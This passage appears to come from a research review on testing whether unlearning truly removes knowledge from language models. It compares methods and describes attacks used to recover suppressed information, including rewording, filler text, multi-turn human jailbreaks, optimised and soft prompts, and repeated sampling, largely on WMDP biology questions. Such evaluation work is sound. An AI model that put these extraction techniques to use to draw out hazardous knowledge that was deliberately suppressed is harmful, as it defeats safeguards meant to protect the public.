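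Sun and colleagues compare DF-MCQ with WHP+, a later method related to the Harry Potter method. WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusals, open questions | Accuracy, five options | Entropy (maximum 1.61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0% | 74.3% | 0.18 |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 36.7% | 1.10 |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 18.9% | 1.61 |

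After unlearning with WHP+, the model answers that Benedetto Varchi, a Florentine historian, came from New York City, but its multiple-choice accuracy is still far above the 20% expected from guessing. After unlearning with DF-MCQ, it answers that it couldn't find any information on him, and its accuracy is no better than chance. Refusals combined with chance-level accuracy are much better evidence that the knowledge is gone than a refusal rate alone. The result was similar on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 88% refusals.

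The DF-MCQ questions contain no refusals, but Sun and colleagues adjusted the strength of the training until the model declined to write about the person. Because they selected for refusal, the 92.7% refusal rate doesn't measure how often a model starts to refuse simply because it has forgotten.

The model was also asked yes-or-no questions and instructed to choose one answer. It said yes to 78% of the 23 true statements and to between 58% and 75% of the false ones, depending on the set. With so few true statements, this difference is weak evidence of leftover knowledge, and most of the 78% probably comes from a tendency to say yes.

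The entropy may also be too high, which is a harder problem. A model trained without any mention of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach would still guess from his name that he was born in a German-speaking country. Sun and colleagues mention such hints themselves. Yet the treated model's entropy is 1.61 for each of the five pairs of people, so it has almost no preference for any option. They define the right target as the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact, which may well be lower. The training also used multiple-choice questions, the same format as the main test, so the model may have learned to spread its probabilities evenly whenever a multiple-choice question mentions the person. Sun and colleagues did not retrain the model or look at its activations to rule this out.

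In October 2026, *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* set a stricter goal, which it calls honest ignorance. The model should lose the answer, say so when asked, and keep answering everything else. The answer is lost when the model no longer ranks the true option consistently in any position, even last.

The method trains the model through two separate channels. The knowledge channel lowers the probability of only the words that carry the answer, such as a person's name. The behaviour channel teaches the model to decline, using as its teacher a frozen copy of the original model with an instruction that the information is unavailable. This copy still holds the answer and tends to complete it once the model being trained has begun to write it, so the researchers block those words from the copy's output.

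They then removed each part in turn. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text, on four-option questions about invented people. A grading model scored the quality of the refusals, with 5 as the top score.

| Version | Quality of refusals | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy when it may not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.42 | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| Without the knowledge channel | 4.10 | 42.5% | 50.0% |
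| Without the behaviour channel | 1.09 | 53.3% | 58.3% |

The second row is the most useful result. That model refuses almost as well as the fully treated one, but when it has to choose an answer, it picks the right one half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Steering, which induces refusals by pushing the model's activations in a certain direction, left accuracy at 45.8%. In both cases, the refusals hid knowledge that appeared when the model had to choose.

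The last row counts against the idea that the two channels have separate functions. This model still had the training that lowers the probability of the answer, yet it got 58.3% right when it could not refuse, compared with 61.7% for the original model on the ordinary test. If the knowledge channel removed the knowledge on its own, accuracy should have fallen much further. Only the two channels together brought it down, and the ablation does not show why.

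With the full method, the model ranked the true answer first 15.8% of the time, second and third 30% each, and last 24.2%. The researchers checked whether anyone could exploit this by discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three. That strategy would be right 28% of the time, hardly better than the 25% for blind guessing, which is good evidence that the ranking no longer reveals the answer on these questions. But the same model still got 40% right on the benchmark's test split, down from 60.8%. The training did not use that split, and a low score there also counts as forgetting. Because the forgetting was weaker on these new questions, it looks more like suppression than removal.

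### How refusal methods compare with the others

These methods are new, and each has been tested mainly by its inventors. Fan and colleagues compared the refusal family with the other two on WMDP's biology questions, using one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Measured by multiple-choice accuracy, methods that train refusals produce less forgetting than the others. We would expect this if the training changes what the model writes but mostly doesn't change how it ranks the answer options.

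The refusal methods varied more widely on open questions, where Fan and colleagues measured whether the model's free reply still implied the original model's answer. DPO did best among them, and it kept the model about as good as before at following instructions and at school mathematics. IDK+AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" to forget-set questions and to answer others normally, damaged the model's general usefulness much more than DPO did. On forgetting and usefulness combined, the refusal methods ranked behind methods like RMU and ahead of methods like NPO.

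The differences were just as large under adversarial prompts. ELM, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself playing a novice, had almost no resistance, while IDK+AP hardly changed, although both methods aim at refusal-like replies. IDK+AP's stability may not reflect forgetting, because Fan and colleagues measured resistance by multiple-choice accuracy, on which refusal methods had forgotten less to begin with. If a model has kept most of its accuracy, an attack has little left to recover, so its score can stay stable without any forgetting.

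### What to record besides refusals

When a model declines to give the WHO's founding year, a tester should also record the probability it assigns to 1948 compared with, say, 1947 and 1949, much as the TOFU score does for its invented authors. These probabilities have to come from the model itself, with any filter switched off, because measuring a system like ICCU from outside would show only how its software responds.

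Accuracy without the option to refuse is easier to collect and explain. The tester should present the options in several orders and keep the full ranking, which would also reveal whether the true answer always comes last. She also needs enough questions. On 40 questions with four options each, a model that guesses blindly averages ten right but gets 15 or more about one time in twenty. A model that still knows six answers and guesses the rest would average 14.5, so a test of this size could easily miss the remaining knowledge.

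Both numbers mean little until a reference model has answered the same questions. If general knowledge lets the reference model score 35%, then a model that has forgotten the material should also score 35%, and an unlearned model that scores exactly 25% has probably learned to avoid or flatten its answers. The reference model's own refusal rate also settles the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues for that kind of model. If training a reference model costs too much, the tester can ask about invented people instead, at least to find out how often the model refuses when it cannot know the answer.

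## What prompt tests find and what they miss

If optimised prompts can stand in for all other contexts, searching for them should reveal at least as much hidden knowledge as milder changes to a question do. Several studies have tried both kinds of test on unlearned models. Sometimes the search found knowledge that nothing else had revealed, but in other cases adding irrelevant text to the question, or even asking the plain question, produced more correct answers than the search.

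### Changing the wording

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested how well eight unlearning methods withstand ordinary changes to a question, using three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, had attacked the same eight methods on one Llama model, partly by altering the model itself. Jang and colleagues changed only the prompts, and did not use a search to find them. They had a language model rewrite WMDP's biology questions as conversations or poems, remove their technical terms, or translate them. In other versions, they put irrelevant filler text before the question.

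For each version, the researchers recorded the model's written answer and the answer letter it gave the highest probability. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations.

Before unlearning with ELM, Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it answered about 30% correctly, and rewriting or translating the questions never raised this above about 36%. Adding filler text in English or Latin raised it to about 40%, and filler in a third language raised it to 57.3%. The filler contained no biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. With the filler added, probes could also recover the answers again. The same text raised an ELM version of Mistral from 28.9% to 47.2% and one of Llama 3 from 34.5% to 59.2%. Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM may only suppress the knowledge.

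Rewording the prompts hardly changed the scores of models unlearned with the other seven methods. An RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored between 26% and 34% whatever the wording, and probes found nothing useful in its activations. Jang and colleagues say that RMU and TAR, a method meant to withstand tampering, remove knowledge more robustly. But four of the seven methods, including TAR, lowered the models' scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge. Rewording may have little effect on those models because they have become worse at answering questions of any kind.

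### Missing answers

RMU models often give no usable answer. Across the different wordings, only about 40% of the Zephyr model's replies were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. On the original questions, 37% of the replies were usable, and 39% of those were correct. When the reply was unusable, the letter with the highest probability was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing.

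So the model was not hiding knowledge by leaving questions unanswered, but the answers it did give show some. It scored fourteen points above chance on about 470 questions, where luck would typically move a guesser's score by two points. These may be the easier questions, which a model could answer from general biology. Comparison with a reference model would settle this, but the study did not include one.

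The same distinction explains some large increases reported in earlier work. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that rephrasing a question or adding a few solved examples can raise accuracy more than tenfold. The largest increase, 1,750%, came from a Llama 3 model treated with LLMU, a form of gradient ascent. Its accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing because the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong.

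On biology questions, translation raised the same model's accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.4% to 48.6%. The model therefore answered about 5% of the plain questions and 77% of the translated ones, so translation mainly made it answer more often. The clearest sign that it still held some of the knowledge was its 59.4% accuracy on the plain questions it answered, though there were only about 64 of them. Jang and colleagues think format problems of this kind explain many of the recoveries others have reported.

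### Search compared with other prompts

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) compared an automated search adapted to unlearned models with milder prompts on the same models. The milder prompts were the plain WMDP questions, the same questions preceded by solved examples, and two kinds of scripted conversation. The unlearning methods tested were RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and OrthoGrad, which adjusts each forgetting update so that it interferes less with the retain set. Scoring followed WMDP's usual method, which uses the probability the model gives each answer letter, so missing answers could not distort the scores.

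The table gives the percentage of biology questions answered correctly. For the example questions and the conversations, it shows the best result among the types tried. The untreated models scored 69.1% (Llama-3-8B) and 65.9% (Zephyr-7B).

| Model and method | Plain questions | With example questions | Scripted conversation | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 25.0 | 24.7 | 25.7 | 28.1 |
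| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 39.1 | 25.9 | 49.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 62.5 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 28.6 | 30.9 | 36.4 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 49.3 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.8 | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 47.4 |

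On Llama-3-8B, the search was the best test. It raised the OrthoGrad model's score from 27.4% to 62.5%, not far below the untreated model's, while the example questions and the conversations left it at chance. A tester who had used only these milder prompts would have missed nearly all of this knowledge.

On Zephyr-7B, example questions from ordinary school and college biology brought out more from the ELM model (55.8%) than the search did (49.3%), and so did one of the scripted conversations. With SimNPO, even the plain questions brought out more than the search, by 45.6% to 41.4%. The argument for the proxy treats the search result as the worst context a model could meet, and these results contradict that.

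Adding example questions to the prompt mostly failed to restore knowledge, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the examples can also keep a model from showing what it knows. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe biology questions on topics close to the forbidden ones. The SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B answered 67% of these correctly without examples and 25% with them, so the examples evidently disrupted the model. Several models also scored exactly 24.67% on the forbidden questions, which suggests that they gave the same letter every time.

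RMU resisted the search best on both models, and Diamant and colleagues describe the result on Llama-3-8B as robust erasure. But RMU also cut that model's score on the safe biology questions from 100% to 26% and its MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%, so the model lost much more than the forget set. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B kept nearly all of its MMLU score, and there is good evidence that it also kept the forbidden knowledge.

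### Searches that failed against RMU

Li and colleagues published this version of Zephyr-7B with WMDP, and Jang and colleagues judged it robust. Doshi and Stickland trained it further on general web text and then retested it on WMDP's biology questions. It scored 65.7%, against 66.3% for the original model. Brief training on general web text could hardly have taught it that much specialised biology, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The prompt tests that the model withstood had missed this knowledge.

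Researchers have tried to get knowledge out of RMU models by prompting since 2024, with mixed results. When Li and colleagues tried optimised prompts in a small test, they got gibberish. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers an explanation. The search for an optimised prompt uses the model's gradients to estimate which word changes would make the target answer more likely. RMU disturbs the activations on forbidden topics so much that the gradients carry almost no useful information, so the search changes words more or less at random. This would happen whether or not the model still held the answer.

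People did better than the early searches. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers spent a total of 240 hours trying to get an RMU model to answer 43 open-ended questions from the biology part of WMDP. They succeeded on about 17 more questions than the best of six automated attacks, and on 11 more than all six combined. They had the advantage of unlimited time per question and more than one turn of conversation, which about 86% of their successes needed. The automated attacks had only one turn. The testers had no expertise in biosecurity, which makes it less likely that they supplied the answers themselves.

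In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrases, translations and added examples made little difference to an RMU model, but an adapted prompt search raised its accuracy to 53.9%. Diamant and colleagues used the published code for the same search and got only 36.4% from the Zephyr model. Someone who saw only the lower figure might have concluded that little knowledge was left.

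When a search finds no prompt that recovers the knowledge, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how good the search was. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence depends on s, the share of suppressed models (those that still hold the knowledge but don't show it) that pass the test. RMU models withstood rewording, translation, example questions and the first automated searches while they still held the knowledge. For RMU, s is therefore close to 1 on those tests, and passing them is almost no evidence that the knowledge is gone.

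Further training has restored this Zephyr model's knowledge, so a tester can use it to check a prompt search before treating the search's failures as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The spread between 36.4% and 53.9% suggests that she should run the search more than once.

### Plain and adversarial questions on TOFU

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, also from August 2026, reports a much larger gap between adversarial and ordinary questions. The researchers trained a small Llama model on all the TOFU authors and applied four unlearning methods to it, including AltPO, which rewards plausible alternatives to the true answer. They then asked 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight adversarial styles, such as role play and appeals to authority. When a prompt failed, another language model rewrote it and tried again. The four treated models gave 1,280 replies in total.

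| Method | Forget quality (plain questions) | Leakage under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| Untreated model | not reported | 87.5% |

Plain translations of the same questions into seven languages drew out the supposedly unlearned information in only 2.95% of cases. Taken at face value, the adversarial prompts uncovered nearly all of that information, while ordinary variations of the questions uncovered almost none.

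But the adversarial element may have mattered less than these figures suggest. One of the eight styles adds little more than a request for a full factual answer, and it still produced leakage of 77.5% to 82.5%. Some of the gap probably comes from the grading model, which scores each reply from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. These scores correlate strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, the measure of shared wording, but wrong answers can share a lot of wording with right ones. When asked about the parents of an invented author, one model said they were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, yet the reply scored 0.739. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, two of the seven counted as leaks were wrong, and one real leak had been missed.

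The study also did not try the adversarial prompts on a model that had never learned about the authors. Such a model would get some answers right by guessing, especially if it had several tries. The researchers' main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for other replies. One treated model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style. Some of the leaks are therefore real, but the figures don't show how many.

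For translated questions, the researchers counted a leak when a reply shared enough wording with the true answer. If a model answered a Japanese question in Japanese, a correct reply would share almost no words with an English reference answer. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks, while German had the most, at 10%. The researchers did not run this test on the untreated model, so the low leak rate of 2.95% could reflect successful forgetting or a measure that misses most leaks.

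### One reply or many

Most of these tests use a single reply to each prompt, often a greedy one, built from the most probable word at each step. Suppose an unlearned model assigns a 40% probability to 1949 as the year the WHO was founded and 30% to 1948, the correct year. Its greedy reply is always 1949, but if it sampled its replies from these probabilities, about three in ten users would see 1948. Someone who asked ten times would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of seeing it at least once.

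Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this effect. Their score is the expected value of the worst leak among k random replies:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where S₁ to S_k are the leakage scores of the individual replies. If each reply either gives the answer or doesn't, and gives it with probability p, the score for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The researchers generated 200 replies to each question and estimated the score from all possible selections of k of them. The following results are for a small Llama model on TOFU, where a reply counts as a leak if it implies the true answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is the researchers' own method.

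| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The reference model never saw the forgotten authors, but it reaches 62.2% because it guesses many of the answers when given 128 tries. Guessing could therefore account for part of rises like the one for NPO, which Reisizadeh and colleagues take as evidence that unlearning gives only an illusion of forgetting. In a test on news articles, a reference model that had not trained on the article was asked which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route. It gave the correct number, 669, in one of its 64 replies.

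The gap from the reference model is more informative. With one reply, the model trained on all authors scores 11.9 points above the reference model, and the NPO model scores 3.7 points above it. With 128 replies, the gaps are 26.4 and 12.3 points. On this crude measure, the NPO model retains about a third of the gap with one reply and nearly half with 128. Repeated sampling reveals knowledge that a single reply would miss, though much less than you might infer from the 74.5% figure.

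Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for this kind of test. Random guessing on a four-option question has a 90% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight tries. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that leakage from an RMU model on WMDP rises with the number of tries, but on the multiple-choice version that would happen even if the model held none of the knowledge. They found a similar rise on open-ended questions, which is better evidence, though again they had no reference model.

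Repeated sampling can also change the result of a prompt search. A tester who checks each optimised prompt with one greedy reply will reject a prompt that makes the true answer the second most probable, even though a user who typed that prompt would often see the answer.

### Training a model to pass the test

RULE does so well in the table because its training targets this test. During training, the developer repeatedly samples the model's replies, adds to the forget set any that leak information, and trains against them. A model with no knowledge of the authors in TOFU's questions should give the true answer about as often as the reference model, which does so for 62.2% of the questions within 128 tries. The RULE model does so for only 4.1%, a result Reisizadeh and colleagues describe as no information leakage. It has either stopped giving definite answers or learned to avoid the true ones.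 If it has learned to avoid them, its weights must still carry some information about which answers are true.

The same problem arises with training against optimised prompts. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025) first searched for strings that bring back knowledge about real people, such as J. K. Rowling, in a Llama 3 model unlearned with NPO. The search raised the average overlap between the model's replies and the true answers from about 40% to 55.2%, although they report the second figure as the share of questions for which the knowledge was recovered. Strings they had optimised on the original model worked nearly as well as strings optimised on the unlearned one.

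They then trained models to resist such attacks. Searching for new prompts at every training step would be slow, so they searched for small changes to the model's activations instead. Their reasoning was that any adversarial prompt has to work by changing the activations. In each round, one step finds the change δ, up to a maximum size κ, that makes the true answer most probable. The next step adjusts the weights θ to make the answer less probable in spite of that change. For the version that uses gradient ascent, the goal is

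min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of log p(answer | question, δ; θ) ]

The NPO version, AdvNPO, uses NPO's loss in place of log p. It lowered the overlap score on the forget set to 15.5%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary NPO and 76.9% for the untreated model. It also did more damage to related knowledge the model was supposed to keep, lowering that score to 63.3%, compared with 75.1% for NPO. When Yuan and colleagues ran their search again, the forget-set score rose only about half as much as it had for NPO.

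AdvNPO is clearly a better defence against this search, but that isn't evidence of removal. The training changes the model's activations and rewards a low probability for the true answer under each change it tries. A model can achieve this by losing the knowledge or by suppressing it more thoroughly, and the formula doesn't favour losing it. Yuan and colleagues judged the outcome by the model's outputs and by their own search, which closely resembles the changes the model was trained to resist, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

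Training a model against a search for adversarial prompts makes that search less useful as a test, because more models that suppress the knowledge without losing it will pass. Developers who report that a model withstood a search should therefore say whether they trained it against that kind of search.

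## When the prompt supplies the answer

Prompt tests can also make the opposite error, when a search finds a prompt that produces an answer the model doesn't hold. A prompt that openly contains the answer, such as a request to repeat "1948", is easy to exclude. An optimised prompt is harder to judge, because the search gives it the same score whether it draws out a year stored in the model or encodes the year in text that people can't read.

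Researchers met this problem before they tested unlearning, when they used optimised prompts to measure how many facts a model knows. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of that work, notes that optimised prompts bring out more facts than hand-written ones, but that it remains unclear whether they do so by leaking new knowledge into the model.

### Soft prompts

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined soft prompts, which are made of freely adjustable numerical vectors instead of words. Earlier studies had used soft prompts to recover supposedly unlearned information and had blamed the unlearning methods for failing to remove it. For each TOFU question, Chen and colleagues searched for vectors that made the model produce the true answer, and counted how many were needed. If unlearning removes knowledge, an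 unlearned model should need more vectors than one that still holds it.

The test covered nine versions each of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each model, one version had never trained on TOFU, one had trained on it, and seven had trained on it and then gone through different unlearning methods. The table gives the average number of vectors.

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
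| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, refusal training | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned, gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned, four other methods | 3.06 to 3.23 | 3.11 to 3.24 |

Llama 2 came out before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, so it cannot have held the answers to questions about them. It still produced those answers, and it needed about as many prompt vectors as the model trained on them.

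Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two versions (the lowest p-value was 0.509). But the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of one vector, because the number of vectors varied greatly from question to question and a p-value that high for a gap of 0.45 suggests only about fifty observations per version. The case against soft prompts holds even if the versions are not exactly equal, because a model with no knowledge of the authors still gives the right answers. With a longer search, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

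In the same test on Harry Potter questions, the models needed between four and seven vectors on average. The comparison model was an ordinary Llama 3, which was surely trained on text about Harry Potter, so those results don't show how a model without the knowledge would behave.

Next, Chen and colleagues left out the question and searched for vectors that would make a model produce random strings of characters, which no model could have learned. A single vector could force 150 characters, and ten could force over 400. Each character was one of 94, so a string of 150 carries 150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 980 bits, all of which must have come from the vector.

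Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, reached a similar result while studying how compactly a model's input can store text. Given one input vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens (words or word fragments) of prose, or 792 tokens of random words. The vector added about 1,094 correct tokens for old books, which the model had probably read in training, and 1,072 for fan fiction published after the model's release, so it made almost no difference whether the model had seen the text before. The researchers estimated that one vector can hold over 4,500 bits, which is more than the roughly 2,550 bits needed for the complete answer key to WMDP's biology questions.

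Chen and colleagues explain these results by comparing soft prompts to prompt tuning, a way of training a model with little compute by keeping its weights fixed and changing only some vectors added to the input. Prompt tuning uses the same few vectors for many examples, whereas this test fits separate vectors to each answer. The tester is in effect training the model on the answer and then checking whether the model can give it.

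A leak was strong evidence against removal because we assumed that 95% of models without the knowledge would pass the test. If the tester optimises a soft prompt for each answer, both models without the knowledge and suppressed models always fail. By Bayes' rule, a leak then doesn't change the probability of removal.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a trace in the vectors themselves by training a classifier to distinguish vectors found on the model that never saw TOFU from vectors found on the model that did. The classifier separated its training examples, but its output did not show which group the unlearned models belonged to.

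### Prompts made of real words

Most optimised prompts consist of real tokens, which give the search much less freedom. Chen and colleagues say such prompts are weaker at forcing a particular output and might therefore suit this kind of test better. But the searches take a lot of computation, so attackers often use them to force only the first few words of a reply and hope the model will continue from there. It is unclear whether that would be enough to bring out a specific forgotten passage, and Chen and colleagues leave the question to future work.

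Short answers are easy to force even when the prompt must consist of real tokens. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a model predict the actual next token in passages from Wikipedia. They succeeded at least 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already thought most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. With four tokens or fewer, they could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

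A multiple-choice answer is a single letter and a year is only a few tokens long, so a tester who optimises a separate prompt for each question can get the right answer from almost any model. The same method can also produce wrong answers, which suggests a simple check. If a tester finds a prompt that makes the model answer "1948" when asked when the WHO was founded, they can run the same search for "1947" and "1949". If all three years take prompts of about the same length, the search has not shown that the model knows the date. If 1948 is consistently easier or harder to produce than the other two, the difference is probably not due to chance.

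### Testing on other questions

A better safeguard is to optimise one prompt on a few questions and then test it on other questions. The prompt can't contain the answers to those other questions unless they can be guessed from the answers that were used to optimise it.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that such guessing can matter a lot. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, as in "Dante was born in ___". For each type of fact, such as birthplaces, they optimised a few prompt vectors on some examples and tested them on others. Accuracy rose from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%. They repeated the search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it still got some answers right.

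The facts had patterns that a search could exploit. In the data used for the search, Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, so a prompt that always produced "Antarctica" did well. Other answers appeared in the question itself, such as when it asked who makes the Chevrolet Impala. Prompts made of real tokens got nothing out of the random copy, but on the real BERT they exploited the same patterns. One of them made the model answer "bishop" to every question about what position somebody had held.

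Zhong and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by separating the "easy" facts, which other models could predict after seeing only the examples used in the search, from the rest.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Optimised vectors | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The optimised vectors gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. Much of the improvement probably came from patterns in the examples, but the gain on the hard facts suggests that the vectors also brought out some knowledge BERT already had. Zhong and colleagues caution that some of the hard facts may also be predictable in ways their simple models missed.

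### Counting the bits in a prompt

The best-known recovery with a prompt of real tokens comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where a prompt found by an adapted search raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. The researchers reasoned that a method that doesn't change the weights can recover only knowledge the weights still hold. Soft prompts show that this isn't true in general. Feng and colleagues also question whether it is true for this prompt, by comparing the information in the answers with the information the prompt could hold.

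There are about 1,300 questions with four options each, so each answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The model got about 55% of them right:

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The prompt was 100 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000:

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prompt therefore has room for every answer the model got right. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the prompt reactivated old knowledge or added new knowledge.

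If anything, the first figure is too high. A prompt that supplied the answers to 520 questions and left the model to guess the other 780 would also reach 55%, and would need only 1,040 bits. But the calculation shows only how much the prompt could hold, not whether the search put the answers there or whether the model could have read them.

The search used only six of the questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, so it could have picked up information about the other 1,267 or so answers only indirectly. One possible source is a pattern in the answers, such as the longest option often being correct. Another is the RMU model, but if the search drew the information from that model's weights, then the weights held it, which is what the test was meant to find out. A third is the original model, which does hold the knowledge, because the search also favours prompts that bring the RMU model's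 activations closer to the original's. However, it compared activations on only the same six questions, so it could not have gained much information this way.

The prompt most likely helped the RMU model use knowledge it still had. Doshi and Stickland found that further training on general web text restores this model's score, which supports this explanation because the tester supplied no prompt in that case.

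### A prompt from an overfitted model

To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on WMDP's biology questions until it had memorised the answers. They optimised a prompt on this copy using seven of the questions, then placed the prompt before the questions they gave to the original model. The original model's accuracy on the whole set rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, a gain of about 175 questions, which is far too many to be luck.

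They take this as evidence that an optimised prompt can inject knowledge. They may be right, since the search relied on the overfitted copy, which knew all the answers. But seven questions again give the search very little information. The prompt may instead have made the original model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, for instance by stopping it from favouring one letter. The model could then have used biology it already knew.

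Two further searches could separate these explanations, but Feng and colleagues report neither. One would optimise a prompt directly on the original model, and the other would optimise a prompt on a copy overfitted to wrong answers. If the prompt from the wrong-answer copy raised the score by as much, knowledge of the right answers could not be the cause.

Whichever explanation is right, it is misleading to compare an unlearned model tested with an optimised prompt to the original model tested without one, because an optimised prompt added 14 points to the score of a model that had not undergone unlearning. The original model scored 64.4% without an optimised prompt and might score higher with one, so the RMU model's 53.9% may be less of a recovery than it appears.

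### Letters and written answers

The RMU model's 53.9% also depends on how its answers are scored. Feng and colleagues got this figure by counting the most probable letter as the model's answer. When they scored its open-ended answers instead, the same prompt gave only 26.3%. They suspect that the prompt mainly improves performance on multiple-choice questions and overstates the model's knowledge.

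A prompt that somehow encoded a list of correct letters would produce this gap, because the letters wouldn't help a model write out the answers. A prompt that brought out real knowledge only in the multiple-choice format would produce it too. The model needs some information about the answers to pick the right letter for over half of the questions, since blind guessing would get a quarter. The low score in open generation doesn't show whether that information came from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. It does show that someone who wanted written answers would get much less out of the prompt than 53.9% suggests.

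Feng and colleagues found that the answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. They searched for short prompts that would make the model correctly answer 100 questions from each part of WMDP. When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, the searches succeeded nearly as often on the RMU and NPO models as on the original. When it had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, they succeeded much less often on both. When the model had to write out the answer, they succeeded less often on RMU than on the original, but more often on NPO. A tester who used only one of these formats could conclude that NPO had worked well, had hardly worked or had made the answers easier to elicit.

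### The adversarial compression ratio

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may put into the model. They also recommend a measure from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, the adversarial compression ratio, which compares the length of a text with the length of the prompt needed to get it:

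ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly

Suppose a 10-token prompt makes a model produce a 100-token passage word for word, a ratio of 10. With a vocabulary of 32,000, ten tokens can carry at most 150 bits. In Kuratov and colleagues' experiments, prose that the model had never seen took about three bits per token to specify, so a 100-token passage would take about 300 bits. The prompt can supply at most half of that, so the rest must come from the weights.

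If the shortest prompt anyone finds is 100 tokens long, the ratio is 1. Such a prompt could carry 1,500 bits, five times as many as are needed to specify the passage, so the whole passage could have come from the prompt. The model may still have memorised the passage, but this result is not evidence that it has.

The researchers who proposed the ratio count a text as memorised if its ratio is above 1. Bit-counting alone doesn't justify a threshold that low, since even a 25-token prompt, with a ratio of 4, could in principle hold the 300 bits. They justify it with an experiment that measured the ratio for four kinds of text with Pythia-1.4B, a small model whose training data is public.

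| Text | Average ratio | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotes | 1.17 | 48% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| News sentences published after training | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

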